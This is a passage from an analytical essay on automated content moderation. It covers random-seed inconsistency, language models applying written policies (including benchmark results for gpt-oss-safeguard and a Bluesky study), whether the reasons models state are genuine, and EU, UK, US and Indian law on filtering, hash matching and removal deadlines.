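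Gomez and colleagues assess the effect of random seeds on moderation decisions against the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that protects freedom of expression. Under the covenant, a state may restrict expression only through law that people can know in advance, and only as far as necessary. A user can try to follow a rule against hateful posts, but she cannot foresee how a random seed will affect the decision on her post. The covenant binds states, not companies, so the objection is strongest where a statute effectively requires platforms to filter.

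Human judges also disagree, so the outcome of a case has always depended partly on who hears it. The German prosecutors who judged the same 156 posts did not agree on all of them. Human disagreement excuses some inconsistency in machines, but judges usually disagree for reasons that a higher court can examine. There is no such reason when two models that differ only in their random seeds reach different results.

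A company can detect the problem cheaply, though, which is impossible with a single human decision. It can train several versions of a classifier, run them all on each post and let software act alone only where they agree. The 600 disputed posts in the example would go to human reviewers, with a record of the disagreement. This method would miss the 200 posts that both models misjudge. A regulator could require companies to report the disagreement rate next to precision and recall, because an average error rate does not show how many decisions were nearly arbitrary.

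## Language models that apply a written rule

When a company changes a rule, relabelling the thousands of old posts that trained its classifier is often impractical, as Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify explain in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025). They use the term "policy-as-prompt" for the newer method of putting the rule itself in the prompt, the text that a language model receives.

### From policy text to verdict

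To judge the Belgian user's clip, a company might assemble a prompt from these parts:

1. an instruction that describes the task and lists the permitted answers, such as "promotes terrorism" and "no violation";
2. the policy, with definitions of its terms and its exceptions, for example for news, education and satire;
3. in some systems, earlier posts with the decisions on them;
4. the clip's images or a description of them, the transcript of the voice-over, and any context the company chooses to add, such as the user's other videos.

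Many models generate reasoning before they answer. For this clip, a model might identify the group's emblem, note that the voice-over ridicules the group, and conclude that the exception for satire applies. It then answers in a fixed format that other software can act on. If the company deletes the exception, the next clip like this may be removed, even though nobody has labelled any new posts.

Palla and colleagues point out that one badly worded sentence in a prompt can affect every decision. When a model is instead trained on thousands of labelled posts, one annotator's misunderstanding matters little because the other labels outweigh it.

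### OpenAI's safeguard models

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for this task, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone may download and modify. They apply whatever policy the developer supplies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). They process only text, so they would need a transcript and a description of the images to assess the Belgian clip.

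OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with the general model they came from, with GPT-5, and with Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model. In one test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The other tests used a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022 and ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot. Results on these two datasets are F1 scores, which are high only if precision and recall are both high.

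| Model | Right under all policies | 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (the general model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the test is strict. A model that is right 88% of the time on each of six unrelated policies would be right on all six only 46% of the time. Training the larger model to follow policies raised its score by almost 14 points.

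OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than models that apply a written rule. These models are also slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content goes to Safety Reasoner. If the small classifier passes on only 70% of violations, the system can catch at most 70%, however well the larger model applies the policy.

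### A test on Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models using 4,000 posts with text and images from Bluesky, a social network that publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. Two of the researchers judged each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers gave the models the same policy and compared the models' verdicts with those of Bluesky's own system, which combines commercial software with human moderators. The comparison included 1,000 randomly chosen posts.

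| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba, open) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues stress that the best model, Gemini, nearly tripled Bluesky's F1 score. Gemini found two-thirds of the violations but was wrong in 45% of its flags, while Bluesky made no wrong flags and missed seven in eight violations. A company that deletes posts without review might reasonably prefer Bluesky's result. Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) broke the rules, so a single post changes recall by almost four percentage points, and the gap between Gemini and Gemma may be due to chance.

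A second sample, of 1,000 posts that closely resembled moderated ones but had no label from Bluesky, gives firmer evidence. The researchers judged 35% of these posts to be violations. The four models found 84% to 88% of the violations, with a precision of 72% to 80%. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities.

These scores measure agreement with the researchers, who are not professional moderators and who judged each post without its conversation thread. Bluesky does not publish its instructions to human moderators, so part of the rule in the prompt came from the detailed rules of Hive, Bluesky's software supplier.

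Bluesky's short definitions of its labels total 242 words and its full policy about 3,000, compared with about 26,000 for Meta's policy. Models given only the definitions flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. A company that shortens its prompt to save money may therefore remove more lawful posts.

Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe messages to and from chatbots, did badly. Its F1 on the random posts was 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model Meta built it from scored 0.44. Training on one set of categories evidently made it harder to steer with another.

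### Which platforms use such models

Running Gemini over the 4,000 posts cost up to $49, or slightly more than a cent each. At that price, a platform with a billion posts a day would pay about $12 million a day to check them all. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use these models only on selected posts, or to run smaller ones.

Meta is the clearest case of adoption. Its main published result only compares the new tools with review teams on sexual solicitation, so it does not show how often the tools are wrong. OpenAI applies the method to its own products and has devoted up to 16% of its computing power to safety reasoning in recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that the chat service Discord helped to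 develop the safeguard models, but that does not show that Discord moderates with them.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that platforms did not yet widely let language models work on their own, because of cost, bias and weaker performance outside English. Meta already plans to go further by replacing much of its contractors' work.

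### Wording, examples and language

Palla and colleagues tested how much the presentation of a policy affects a model's accuracy. Moderators at a large music platform labelled 2,115 requests for playlists, some of them hateful or sexual. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted the requests under several versions of the same policy. The model was most accurate with a version that had bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. Converting the policy to another file format also changed the model's accuracy.

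Two versions of the prompt, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%), but the model answered some requests differently depending on the version. Random seeds cause the same problem, called predictive multiplicity, in classifiers, but here the cause is an edit that nobody would regard as a change of rule. The remedy for random seeds, comparing several versions, would work for wordings too. Palla and colleagues also recommend a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

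Examples can also steer a model. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini ten typical past decisions for each label, plus some safe posts, and it did about as well (F1 0.59) as with the full written policy. When given the past decisions most similar to the post under review instead, models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude". These closest precedents were all posts that Bluesky had moderated, which may have made the new post look like a violation.

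Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, on datasets that included the rules of Reddit communities and Facebook's hate-speech policy. Adding similar past cases to the prompt generally helped Jev choose the right rule, but often changed only how readily Laya flagged posts. The paper also cites earlier research in which models favoured the label that appeared most often or last among the examples. If a prompt ends with three removals, the model may be more likely to remove the next post.

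There is less evidence on how the language of a post affects the models' performance. OpenAI tested the safeguard models in 14 languages, but on exam questions rather than moderation. The larger model answered 85% correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. Gaps this large would matter greatly in moderation, but their size there cannot be determined from exam scores.

### Whether the rule changes the verdict

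A model may recognise harmful posts well but make little use of the rule it receives, as Command R+ did in the German tests. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this tendency directly by giving four models the same texts under three separate rules, which covered offensive wording, harmful intention and usable instructions for causing harm. A message that asks how to kill someone and escape punishment breaks the rule on intention but not the rule on instructions, because it contains none. Meta's Llama 3.1 classified it as breaking both.

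Zhang and colleagues then looked only at texts for which the rules on intention and instructions required opposite verdicts. GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right for 17% to 53% of these texts, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 7% to 47%. Guessing each verdict at random would get both right 25% of the time. The answers counted as correct came from a formula applied to another model's scores, so some are doubtful. But in a check of 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with the formula on 84% of the answers about intention and 98% of those about instructions. Errors in the answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

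Language models also have difficulty with exceptions. For *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts divided the public policies of several large platforms into 93 elementary rules and recorded how they interact, for example when an exception for raising awareness overrides a ban. Ten models had to identify these interactions, and the best scored 64.8 out of 100 on an average of F1 scores. The best score for recognising whether a post and its image contained enough information for a decision was 64.5. A model that decides without enough information may mistake a picture from a first-aid course for gore, or gore for a first-aid picture. Von Cossel's Rulemapping avoids part of the problem because an ordinary program combines the elements of the offence.

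### Which objections remain

Critics in 2020 described automated moderation as rigid, slow to change and unable to give grounds for its decisions. Language models that apply written rules largely avoid the rigidity, because they can consider definitions, exceptions and context that a fixed category excludes. Written rules are also faster to update, although a careful company still has to test each new wording before using it. The models can give reasons for their decisions, but those may not be the reasons that determined the verdict.

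Gillespie's objection that companies impose one set of values on everyone still applies, because a better method of applying a rule does not settle who should write it. Neumann and colleagues add that moderators who argue over hard cases also revise the rule and keep up their knowledge of the community. Volunteers who hand this work to a model may lose that knowledge, and the community may start to phrase its rules to suit the model. Palla and colleagues worry that companies may similarly prefer simple rules because models apply them more consistently.

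Companies can now automate the drafting of rules too. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that researches a topic on the web and writes a moderation policy. Its policies raised the average F1 of a small Llama model from 0.752 to 0.792, but the system can produce a rule that no user or legislator has discussed.

The distinctions a language model makes beyond its written prompt are hard to publish. Keydar, Mor and colleagues argue in *Bending the Rules* (2026) that language models in effect generate "rules by the millions", small distinctions that escape ordinary oversight. This seems right about borderline cases. But a company could publish the prompt, which is an advantage over a classifier, whose rule exists only in its labels and internal numbers. Publishing the prompt would help people evade the rule, but it would also let users compare the text the software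 applies with the one they agreed to.

### Huang on accuracy and legitimacy

Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that researchers who test language models for accuracy are mostly measuring the wrong thing.

1. Accuracy requires an agreed standard of correct decisions, and people reasonably disagree about many posts. Even the US Supreme Court had dissents in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases it decided in the 20 years to June 2024.
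2. An accuracy score for individual decisions ignores the trade-off between types of error and the question of who suffers them.
3. Easy and hard cases need different treatment. Easy ones need correct, fast and transparent decisions, while hard ones need good reasons and a chance for users to take part.
4. Moderation is part of how platforms govern, and a private company that limits people's speech without a constitution or an election behind it has to justify its power.

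Huang concludes that companies should aim for legitimate moderation, and that language models can contribute most by identifying hard cases, explaining decisions, informing human reviewers and discussing decisions with users. He would leave hard decisions to people and most easy ones to cheaper classifiers.

The first premise is true of hard cases, but the Supreme Court is a misleading comparison because it chooses to hear mostly hard cases. Huang accepts that the great majority of cases are easy and that accuracy matters for them, so his disagreement with the researchers he criticises is narrower than it appears. The second premise is close to Gillespie's point about accuracy figures, and better measurement would again answer most of it.

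The third premise depends on a reliable way to tell hard cases from easy ones, which Huang's framework cannot provide. If software wrongly classes a satirical post as easy, the platform removes it quickly, without the safeguards for hard cases. Huang suggests using the model's confidence to sort posts but admits that models tend to be overconfident. In Mazzoni and Failla's tests, Jev's confidence was useful in several settings for choosing which posts a person should review, while Laya's was a weaker guide to its errors.

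The fourth premise is the strongest, and it explains why a company with a very accurate model would still owe its users an explanation of its rules. But legitimacy is harder to measure than accuracy, and a company could easily make itself look more legitimate. Polite, fluent explanations might make users more satisfied while the decisions got worse. Huang recognises that explanations can be convincing and wrong, and suggests a right to contest them. But his own workflow increases that risk, because a person would make the decision and a model would then write the reasons.

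### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A legal requirement to give reasons, like the DSA's, can be read in two ways. A reason may have to justify the decision, meaning that the cited rule covers the post, or explain it, meaning that the decision actually depended on that rule. A lawyer can check the justification by comparing the post with the rule. Checking the explanation is harder but matters too, because a reason can look valid even when the model reacted to the user's dialect.

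OpenAI warns that the safeguard models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy they were given. OpenAI chose not to train the models directly on how their reasoning should look because it wants to use that reasoning to learn how they classify posts. This choice makes the reasoning more useful as evidence, though still not reliable.

Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma and Qwen to justify their verdicts and cite passages from the policy. When the models agreed on a post, they tended to cite the same rules (a correlation of 0.82), and when they disagreed, the overlap was weaker (0.58). One would expect this pattern whether the cited rules determined the verdicts or the models picked rules to fit verdicts they had reached in some other way. Each model cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules.

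Huang finds that models can misunderstand a post and still write a good explanation once a person has told them the correct outcome. Regulators should therefore not treat a persuasive explanation as evidence that the decision was made on those grounds. The results of Zhang and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, because if a model gives the same verdict after the rule changes, the rule it cites probably didn't decide the case. Jev and Laya return only an answer and a probability, so another program or a person would have to write any reasons afterwards.

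A company can test a model's stated reasons in a way it can't test a human reviewer's. Suppose a model removes the Belgian clip, and its stated reason is that the voice-over praises the group. The company can submit the clip again without the voice-over. If the verdict changes, the stated reason probably mattered. If it stays the same, the reason is doubtful, although the footage alone might have been enough for removal. Repeating this test on a sample of decisions would show how often the model's stated reasons pass.

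The company must also be able to reconstruct the original decision. Palla and colleagues note that an unwanted verdict may come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both, and that the policy writer, the prompt engineer and the model's supplier may be different people. To find out which of them has to correct the mistake, the company needs to keep the exact prompt, the model version and everything the model received about the post.

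## Duties to detect and the ban on general monitoring

As software gets better at judging posts, the case for legally requiring platforms to use it grows stronger. EU law has limited such requirements since 2000. The UK has no comparable limit and now recommends particular detection tools. Several countries set removal deadlines so short that platforms can hardly meet them without software.

### Prior restraint, general monitoring and specified items

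Balkin compares filtering to prior restraint, which stops speech before it reaches an audience. The classic example is a film board that must approve a film before a cinema may show it. A law that punishes the cinema afterwards may be just as strict, but by then the public has seen the film and can judge the punishment for itself. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, the American Convention on Human Rights prohibits nearly all of them, and the European Court of Human Rights examines them with particular care.

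Article 8 of the DSA rules out any general obligation on companies to monitor their services or actively seek signs of illegal activity. It repeats Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which the leading cases interpret. A company may still choose to monitor its service, and under Article 7 of the DSA it does not lose the hosting exemption merely for doing so.

A court might order YouTube to block further copies of one propaganda film. YouTube's software would then have to compare every upload with the film's fingerprint, so even a duty to find one specified item affects every user. If "general" in the EU's ban on general monitoring referred to the number of files checked, the ban would rule out all duties to find copies. The word more plausibly describes how much the company must look for.

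A law can impose prior restraint, general monitoring, or both. An order to block copies of one film at upload is a prior restraint, but it isn't general monitoring because it targets specific content. A duty to search old posts every night for anything illegal is general monitoring, but it isn't a prior restraint because the posts have already appeared. A duty to check every upload for any illegality before publication is both.

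### Llansó's argument against filtering

Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, objects to the idea that better software will make filtering acceptable. She then worked on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Her argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. A filter that checks posts before they appear makes publication depend on approval, as a film board does.
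2. Human rights law distrusts such approval for reasons that go beyond the censor's mistakes. Everyone must pass the check, including people whom nobody suspects. The speech stops before any court has considered it, and the speaker has to argue for its release.
3. More accurate AI changes only how often the filter is wrong.
4. Better AI therefore leaves the main objection to filtering in place.

The comparison with a film board is imperfect because a board can hold up a film for weeks, whereas a filter usually takes seconds. A user whose post passes the filter therefore loses almost nothing. Human rights treaties bind governments, so the argument applies most directly when a law requires the filter. Balkin's account of collateral censorship explains why a government should not avoid its obligations under those treaties by making a company block the posts.

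Some traditional reasons for distrusting censors concern mistakes. A censor whose job is to find bad material tends to see it where there is none, and an accurate filter would make that mistake less often. Courts have also accepted some prior restraints that come with safeguards. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the US Supreme Court allowed film censorship only if the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected and a judge could decide promptly. A law could require similar safeguards for filters, but judges could not keep up, since YouTube alone removes roughly 130,000 videos a day.

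The third step is easiest to test by imagining a filter that never blocks a lawful post. Two of Llansó's concerns would remain, because the filter would still check everyone and the public would never see what it stops. The second concern matters a great deal when people disagree about the rule. The removal of *The Terror of War* became a national dispute in Norway because people had seen the picture and could repost it. If a filter had blocked it at upload, each user would have received a private notice, and the public would probably have argued much less about Facebook's rule.

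Llansó's argument is therefore strong for satire, war reporting and political speech, even if the software is excellent. It is much weaker for a copy of a known child abuse image, because no court would treat the copy differently from the original and the public gains nothing from seeing it.

### From SABAM to Poland

In SABAM v Netlog (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, considered how much filtering a court may order. SABAM, a Belgian society that manages music copyright, wanted the social network Netlog to stop its users from sharing SABAM members' works without permission, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay. To comply, Netlog would have had to examine almost everything its users stored, identify the protected works, decide which uses were unlawful and block them. The filter would have run indefinitely at Netlog's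 expense and covered works that did not yet exist.

The Court held that this was general monitoring. It added that the filter might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, because copyright exceptions differ between member states and some works are free for anyone to use.

In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland (2019), a Facebook user had shared an article about the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek and called her, among other things, a "corrupt oaf". Austrian courts found the post unlawful, and the Court of Justice held that a national court may order Facebook to remove identical posts, whoever publishes them. The order may also cover equivalent posts if their message is essentially unchanged and contains the elements the court has specified, and if the differences in wording do not require Facebook to make an independent assessment. Facebook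 can then rely on automated search tools. The Court did not rule out worldwide orders.

The judgment assumes that software can recognise a reworded insult without judging it. Word searches could not do this reliably in 2019, because a phrase such as "corrupt oaf" might also appear in a supporter's complaint about the insult or a newspaper's report of the trial. A language model can now usually distinguish these uses from a repeated insult, but it does so by interpreting the post. A host can therefore make an independent assessment even when no employee reads the post. The condition that hosts not be required to make such assessments keeps legal judgments with the courts, so it should exclude any post that needs a fresh legal judgment, whether a person or a model would make it.

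In Poland v Parliament and Council (2022), Poland challenged Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The article makes large content-sharing services liable for users' infringements unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that copyright holders have identified. Poland argued that this forced services to filter uploads. The Court agreed that services with very many uploads have to check them in advance with automatic recognition tools, and that this restricts freedom of expression. But it upheld the article because of its safeguards, which include a complaint procedure with human review.

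The Court's main condition was that a filter must not block lawful uploads. A system that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression, and a service need not block an upload if it would have to make an independent assessment to find the upload unlawful. So when Content ID finds a song in what may be a parody, the law does not require YouTube to block the upload at once.

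Germany turned this condition into rules that a program can apply. Its 2021 law presumes that certain small uses are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of a film or 160 characters of a text, if the upload combines them with other content and uses less than half of the original. The filter must let such uploads through while any dispute continues. These limits do not define parody, so a 20-second parody may also be lawful, but users know in advance what the filter will accept. They can also mark longer extracts as lawful when the filter is about to block them.

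### Russmedia

In August 2018, someone posted an advertisement on Russmedia Digital's Romanian classifieds site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number (SCL, *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, 2025). Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. That quick removal would have protected the company under the usual hosting exemption.

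In December 2025, the Court of Justice instead applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It held that Russmedia was a controller, meaning a company that decides why and how to process personal data, partly because its terms let it reuse the advertisements for its own purposes. The GDPR gives special protection to sensitive data, such as data on a person's health, religion or sex life.

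A marketplace in Russmedia's position must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before it publishes them, as heise online's *Online marketplaces liable for third-party ads under GDPR* explains. It must also check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another exception applies. The marketplace must take security measures against copying, and the hosting exemption does not relieve it of any of these duties.

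| Case | What the company may have to look for | What the judgment assumes about software |
|---|---|---|
| SABAM v Netlog | Nothing, because the order sought was too broad | It may confuse lawful and unlawful sharing |
| Glawischnig-Piesczek | Posts identical or equivalent to one that a court has judged | It can find rewordings without a fresh legal judgment |
| Poland v Parliament | Works that copyright holders have identified | It can spot clear infringements and let doubtful uploads through |
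| Russmedia | Sensitive data about anyone other than the advertiser | It can help to pick out such advertisements for an identity check |

### Whether the cases fit Article 8

SABAM, Glawischnig-Piesczek and Poland are reasonably consistent. A law or court may make a company search for something that a court or copyright holder has identified, provided that the company does not have to decide difficult legal questions itself. Glawischnig-Piesczek stretches this principle to cover equivalent posts, but the injunction still defines them.

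Russmedia is harder to reconcile with the ban because nobody gives the marketplace a list of forbidden advertisements, so it must examine each new one for a broad category of information and then decide whether there is consent. As EU Law Analysis (2025) reports, the Court held that the rules on hosting could not interfere with the GDPR and that these GDPR duties were not general monitoring. This settles which law prevails but does not explain how the marketplace could comply without examining everything its users submit. A second article on Mondaq describes the judgment as possibly another step away from the ban.

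The facts of the case offer a better way to limit the ruling. EU Law Analysis stresses that it concerned sensitive data, and LexBlog warns against overstating its value as a precedent and treats Russmedia's status as a controller as crucial. Instead of using intelligent software, a marketplace can also ask advertisers to complete a form and prove who they are. If, for example, 200 of its 10,000 daily advertisements mention health or sex, its staff can check those 200.

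The same duty would be unworkable on a social network. If 2% of 100 million daily posts mentioned sensitive data, the company would have to check two million posts a day, many by people writing about a friend's illness or a colleague's religion. The category is also broader than it sounds. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal sensitive data, since it may indicate sexual orientation. A better language model would find more of these references, but it could not determine whether the friend had agreed to the post. Mondaq's article predicts that large-scale filtering would lead to unjustified refusals to publish. Applying Russmedia to ordinary posts would therefore conflict with the Poland judgment, which forbids filters that cannot keep lawful uploads online.

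### Britain's measures on intimate images

The e-Commerce Directive stopped applying to the UK when the Brexit transition ended in 2020, and the OSA has no equivalent of Article 8 of the DSA. Ofcom has used this freedom mainly to extend hash matching.

In May 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The measure covers services with a high risk of such abuse if they specialise in pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. It also covers large services with a medium risk. In all cases, it applies only to content communicated publicly.

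The codes of practice are recommendations, but they put strong pressure on companies. The *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* from DSIT, the government department then responsible, explains that a company that follows the relevant measures counts as complying with the Act. A company may choose another method, but must show that the method satisfies the same duties. In September, Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until the end of the month to install hash matching or prove they had something equally effective, and warned of fines of up to 10% of global revenue.

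The measure depends on who has checked the image behind a hash. StopNCII lets a victim compute the hash on her own device, which protects her privacy because the image never leaves her possession. The list's operator therefore cannot confirm that the hash represents an intimate image, and a malicious user could submit the hash of a politician's press photograph. Several consultation respondents raised the risk that unverified hashes would catch other kinds of pictures.

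Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) treats the first match with an unverified hash as grounds for suspicion and review. The company may then remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. It must try to have a hash deleted from the list if it finds that the underlying image is not abusive. With perceptual hashing, a wrong match does not prove this, because the hash may represent a real intimate photograph that merely resembles the flagged picture. The company can judge the underlying image by the flagged picture only when the two hashes match exactly.

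Companies must also balance precision and recall, record how they did so and review the balance at least every six months. Ofcom sets no minimum for either measure. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends more human review if a company sets its system to catch as many copies as possible or uses unverified hashes, and suggests checking samples of content that the software missed. But it accepts that software may determine whether the first match is an intimate image.

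That would keep the politician's photograph from being removed, but it would not help an adult performer whose published picture someone else had maliciously added to the list. Because the picture is intimate, an image classifier would confirm the match, and only a person who checked for consent could discover the mistake. The risk seems worth taking if the performer can appeal quickly, because such cases are probably rare and the harm to victims is severe.

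Survivors raised a different complaint in *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, telling STV News that women still feel obliged to search the internet for pictures of themselves. An Ofcom official replied that a victim would need to report an image only once. This is true of copies on participating services, but hash matching cannot detect an image that nobody has reported or block copies on sites that do not use the list.

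### Unseen child abuse images and terrorism content

On 16 November 2026, Ofcom introduced new measures on unseen child abuse images and terrorism content and extended its existing hash-matching measure for known child abuse images to more services. On the same day, the minister, Murray, laid a new code on proactive technologies and changes to four existing codes before Parliament (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026).

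*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) describes important limits on the measures. The duty to look for unseen images covers only content that users share publicly. Ofcom concluded that it has no power to require client-side scanning, in which software on a user's phone checks a message before the app encrypts it. A service may judge an entire encrypted group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom acknowledged that this could seriously interfere with privacy. A service is exempt from a measure that would materially compromise its security, but high costs alone do not exempt it. The rules would take effect in February 2027 unless Parliament rejects them.

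Ofcom can still try to reach private messages through a technology notice. The accuracy standards for such notices came into force in September 2026, but Martin reports no announcement of an accredited tool.

In June 2025 Ofcom had also proposed automated detection of fraud, but it dropped the proposal because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images. It put off other harms until its 2027 consultation. This caution is justified because an image classifier can often recognise child abuse from the picture alone, whereas an advertisement for a fraudulent investment may look exactly like one for a genuine investment.

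Detecting new child abuse images still takes more judgment than matching copies of known ones. In 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged a photograph that a father in San Francisco took to show a doctor his young son's infection. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. A human reviewer had also looked at the picture, so human review alone does not prevent such mistakes. Ofcom now recommends that services ban users who share child abuse material, which makes quick, well-informed appeals even more important.

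The terrorism measure raises a different problem. In the DCMS press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), the government praises hash matching because platforms can remove a match without anyone having to see it. That is an advantage with child abuse images, but a match with a terrorist film establishes only that somebody has used the footage. The British offence of disseminating a terrorist publication requires an intention to encourage terrorism or recklessness about doing so, and section 192 of the OSA requires companies to consider such mental elements. If a company deletes every match unseen, it will remove journalism along with propaganda.

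The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR, 2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that current policy gives technology providers considerable power and does little about the business models that cause much of the harm. The criticism is fair to the extent that a detection duty leaves a platform's recommendation system and advertising unchanged. It is less convincing for intimate images, because each new copy causes harm and no change to advertising would stop a vengeful former partner from uploading one.

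### Deadlines that require automation

Like Germany's Network Enforcement Act, the EU's regulation on terrorist content sets a deadline that favours automation. Since June 2022, it has required hosts to remove an item within one hour of an order from a national authority. The order identifies the item and gives reasons, so the host does not have to search for it or classify it. But someone must be able to act at any hour, and a small company may find it safest to have a program carry out every order without anyone reading it.

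The regulation exempts material that people publish for journalism, research, art or education. In practice, the authority issuing a removal order has to apply this exemption, because the host has only an hour to comply. Hosts and users can challenge an order in court afterwards. Under the regulation, the separate rules for hosts exposed to terrorist content create no general monitoring obligation and no duty to use automated tools.

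In French constitutional law, the validity of removal deadlines depends heavily on the authority's role. In 2020, the Constitutional Council struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech after a user's complaint and one hour to remove terrorist content or child abuse images after an administrative order. It found that the hate speech rules would encourage companies to remove lawful posts, since they had to judge every complaint quickly under threat of a heavy penalty. In 2022, the council upheld the French law that implements the EU's one-hour rule, which has better provisions for review.

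Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image, real or computer-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows or their representative. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must include a signature and a good-faith statement that the image was published without consent. No court or official reviews the request first. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline.

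The 48-hour deadline is difficult to meet when a platform receives many requests. If it received 50,000 in two days and each took five minutes to review, it would need about 260 people working two eight-hour shifts each. The duty to find copies makes hash matching the obvious solution. The Act also protects platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so a company has a strong incentive to grant a request it doubts. A false complaint about a newsworthy photograph could therefore succeed. British law now also requires removal within 48 hours of a report, and Ofcom planned to consult by the end of 2026 on adding this duty to its codes.

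India has shortened its deadlines much further. Amendments to its rules for online intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026, cut the time for obeying a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three, and the time for handling complaints about intimate images, including artificial ones, from 24 hours to two. The amendments also require services that let users create synthetic media to use technical measures, including automated tools, against unlawful material.

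The three-hour limit may give a company enough time to carry out an order, but it leaves almost no time to question one. A company that receives a doubtful government notice about a political video can either delete the video or risk losing its legal protection before its lawyers finish reviewing the notice. The two-hour limit creates a similar problem for user complaints, because the company must decide for itself whether a complaint is true. Faster software helps find the image and its copies, but it does not provide the evidence needed to determine whether the complaint is honest.

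### Where matching suffices

Matching works best when every copy is illegal whatever its uploader intends. Known child abuse images come closest to this, because almost nobody may publish them for any purpose. The main risks are that the list of known images contains a wrong entry or that an innocent picture has a similar hash. Companies can reduce both risks by checking the entries and testing the matching threshold. Software that looks for previously unidentified images can also help, but people need to review its results because nobody has already judged those pictures.

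Intimate images are nearly as suitable for matching once somebody has established that the person shown objects. Consent may change, so the list of images must allow corrections. For copyright, matching is enough when a user copies an entire film or song without adding anything, but it fails when the user quotes or parodies the work or has a licence that the database does not record.

Despite the new British measure, a match with known terrorist propaganda should usually only send a post to review. The Belgian user's clip, for example, contains frames from a propaganda film, but her mockery is in the soundtrack, which a fingerprint of the images does not record. One exception is a massacre video in its first hours, when matching can stop it from spreading and few people have a legitimate reason to upload the whole recording.

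Software can find every repetition of a sentence that a court has ruled defamatory, but some of those repetitions will be in news reports about the judgment. Threats, hate speech and fraud are often worded differently each time, so the software may have nothing to match. When it does match an old threat, the victim may be quoting it in an appeal for help.

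## Responsibility for what an algorithm selects or removes

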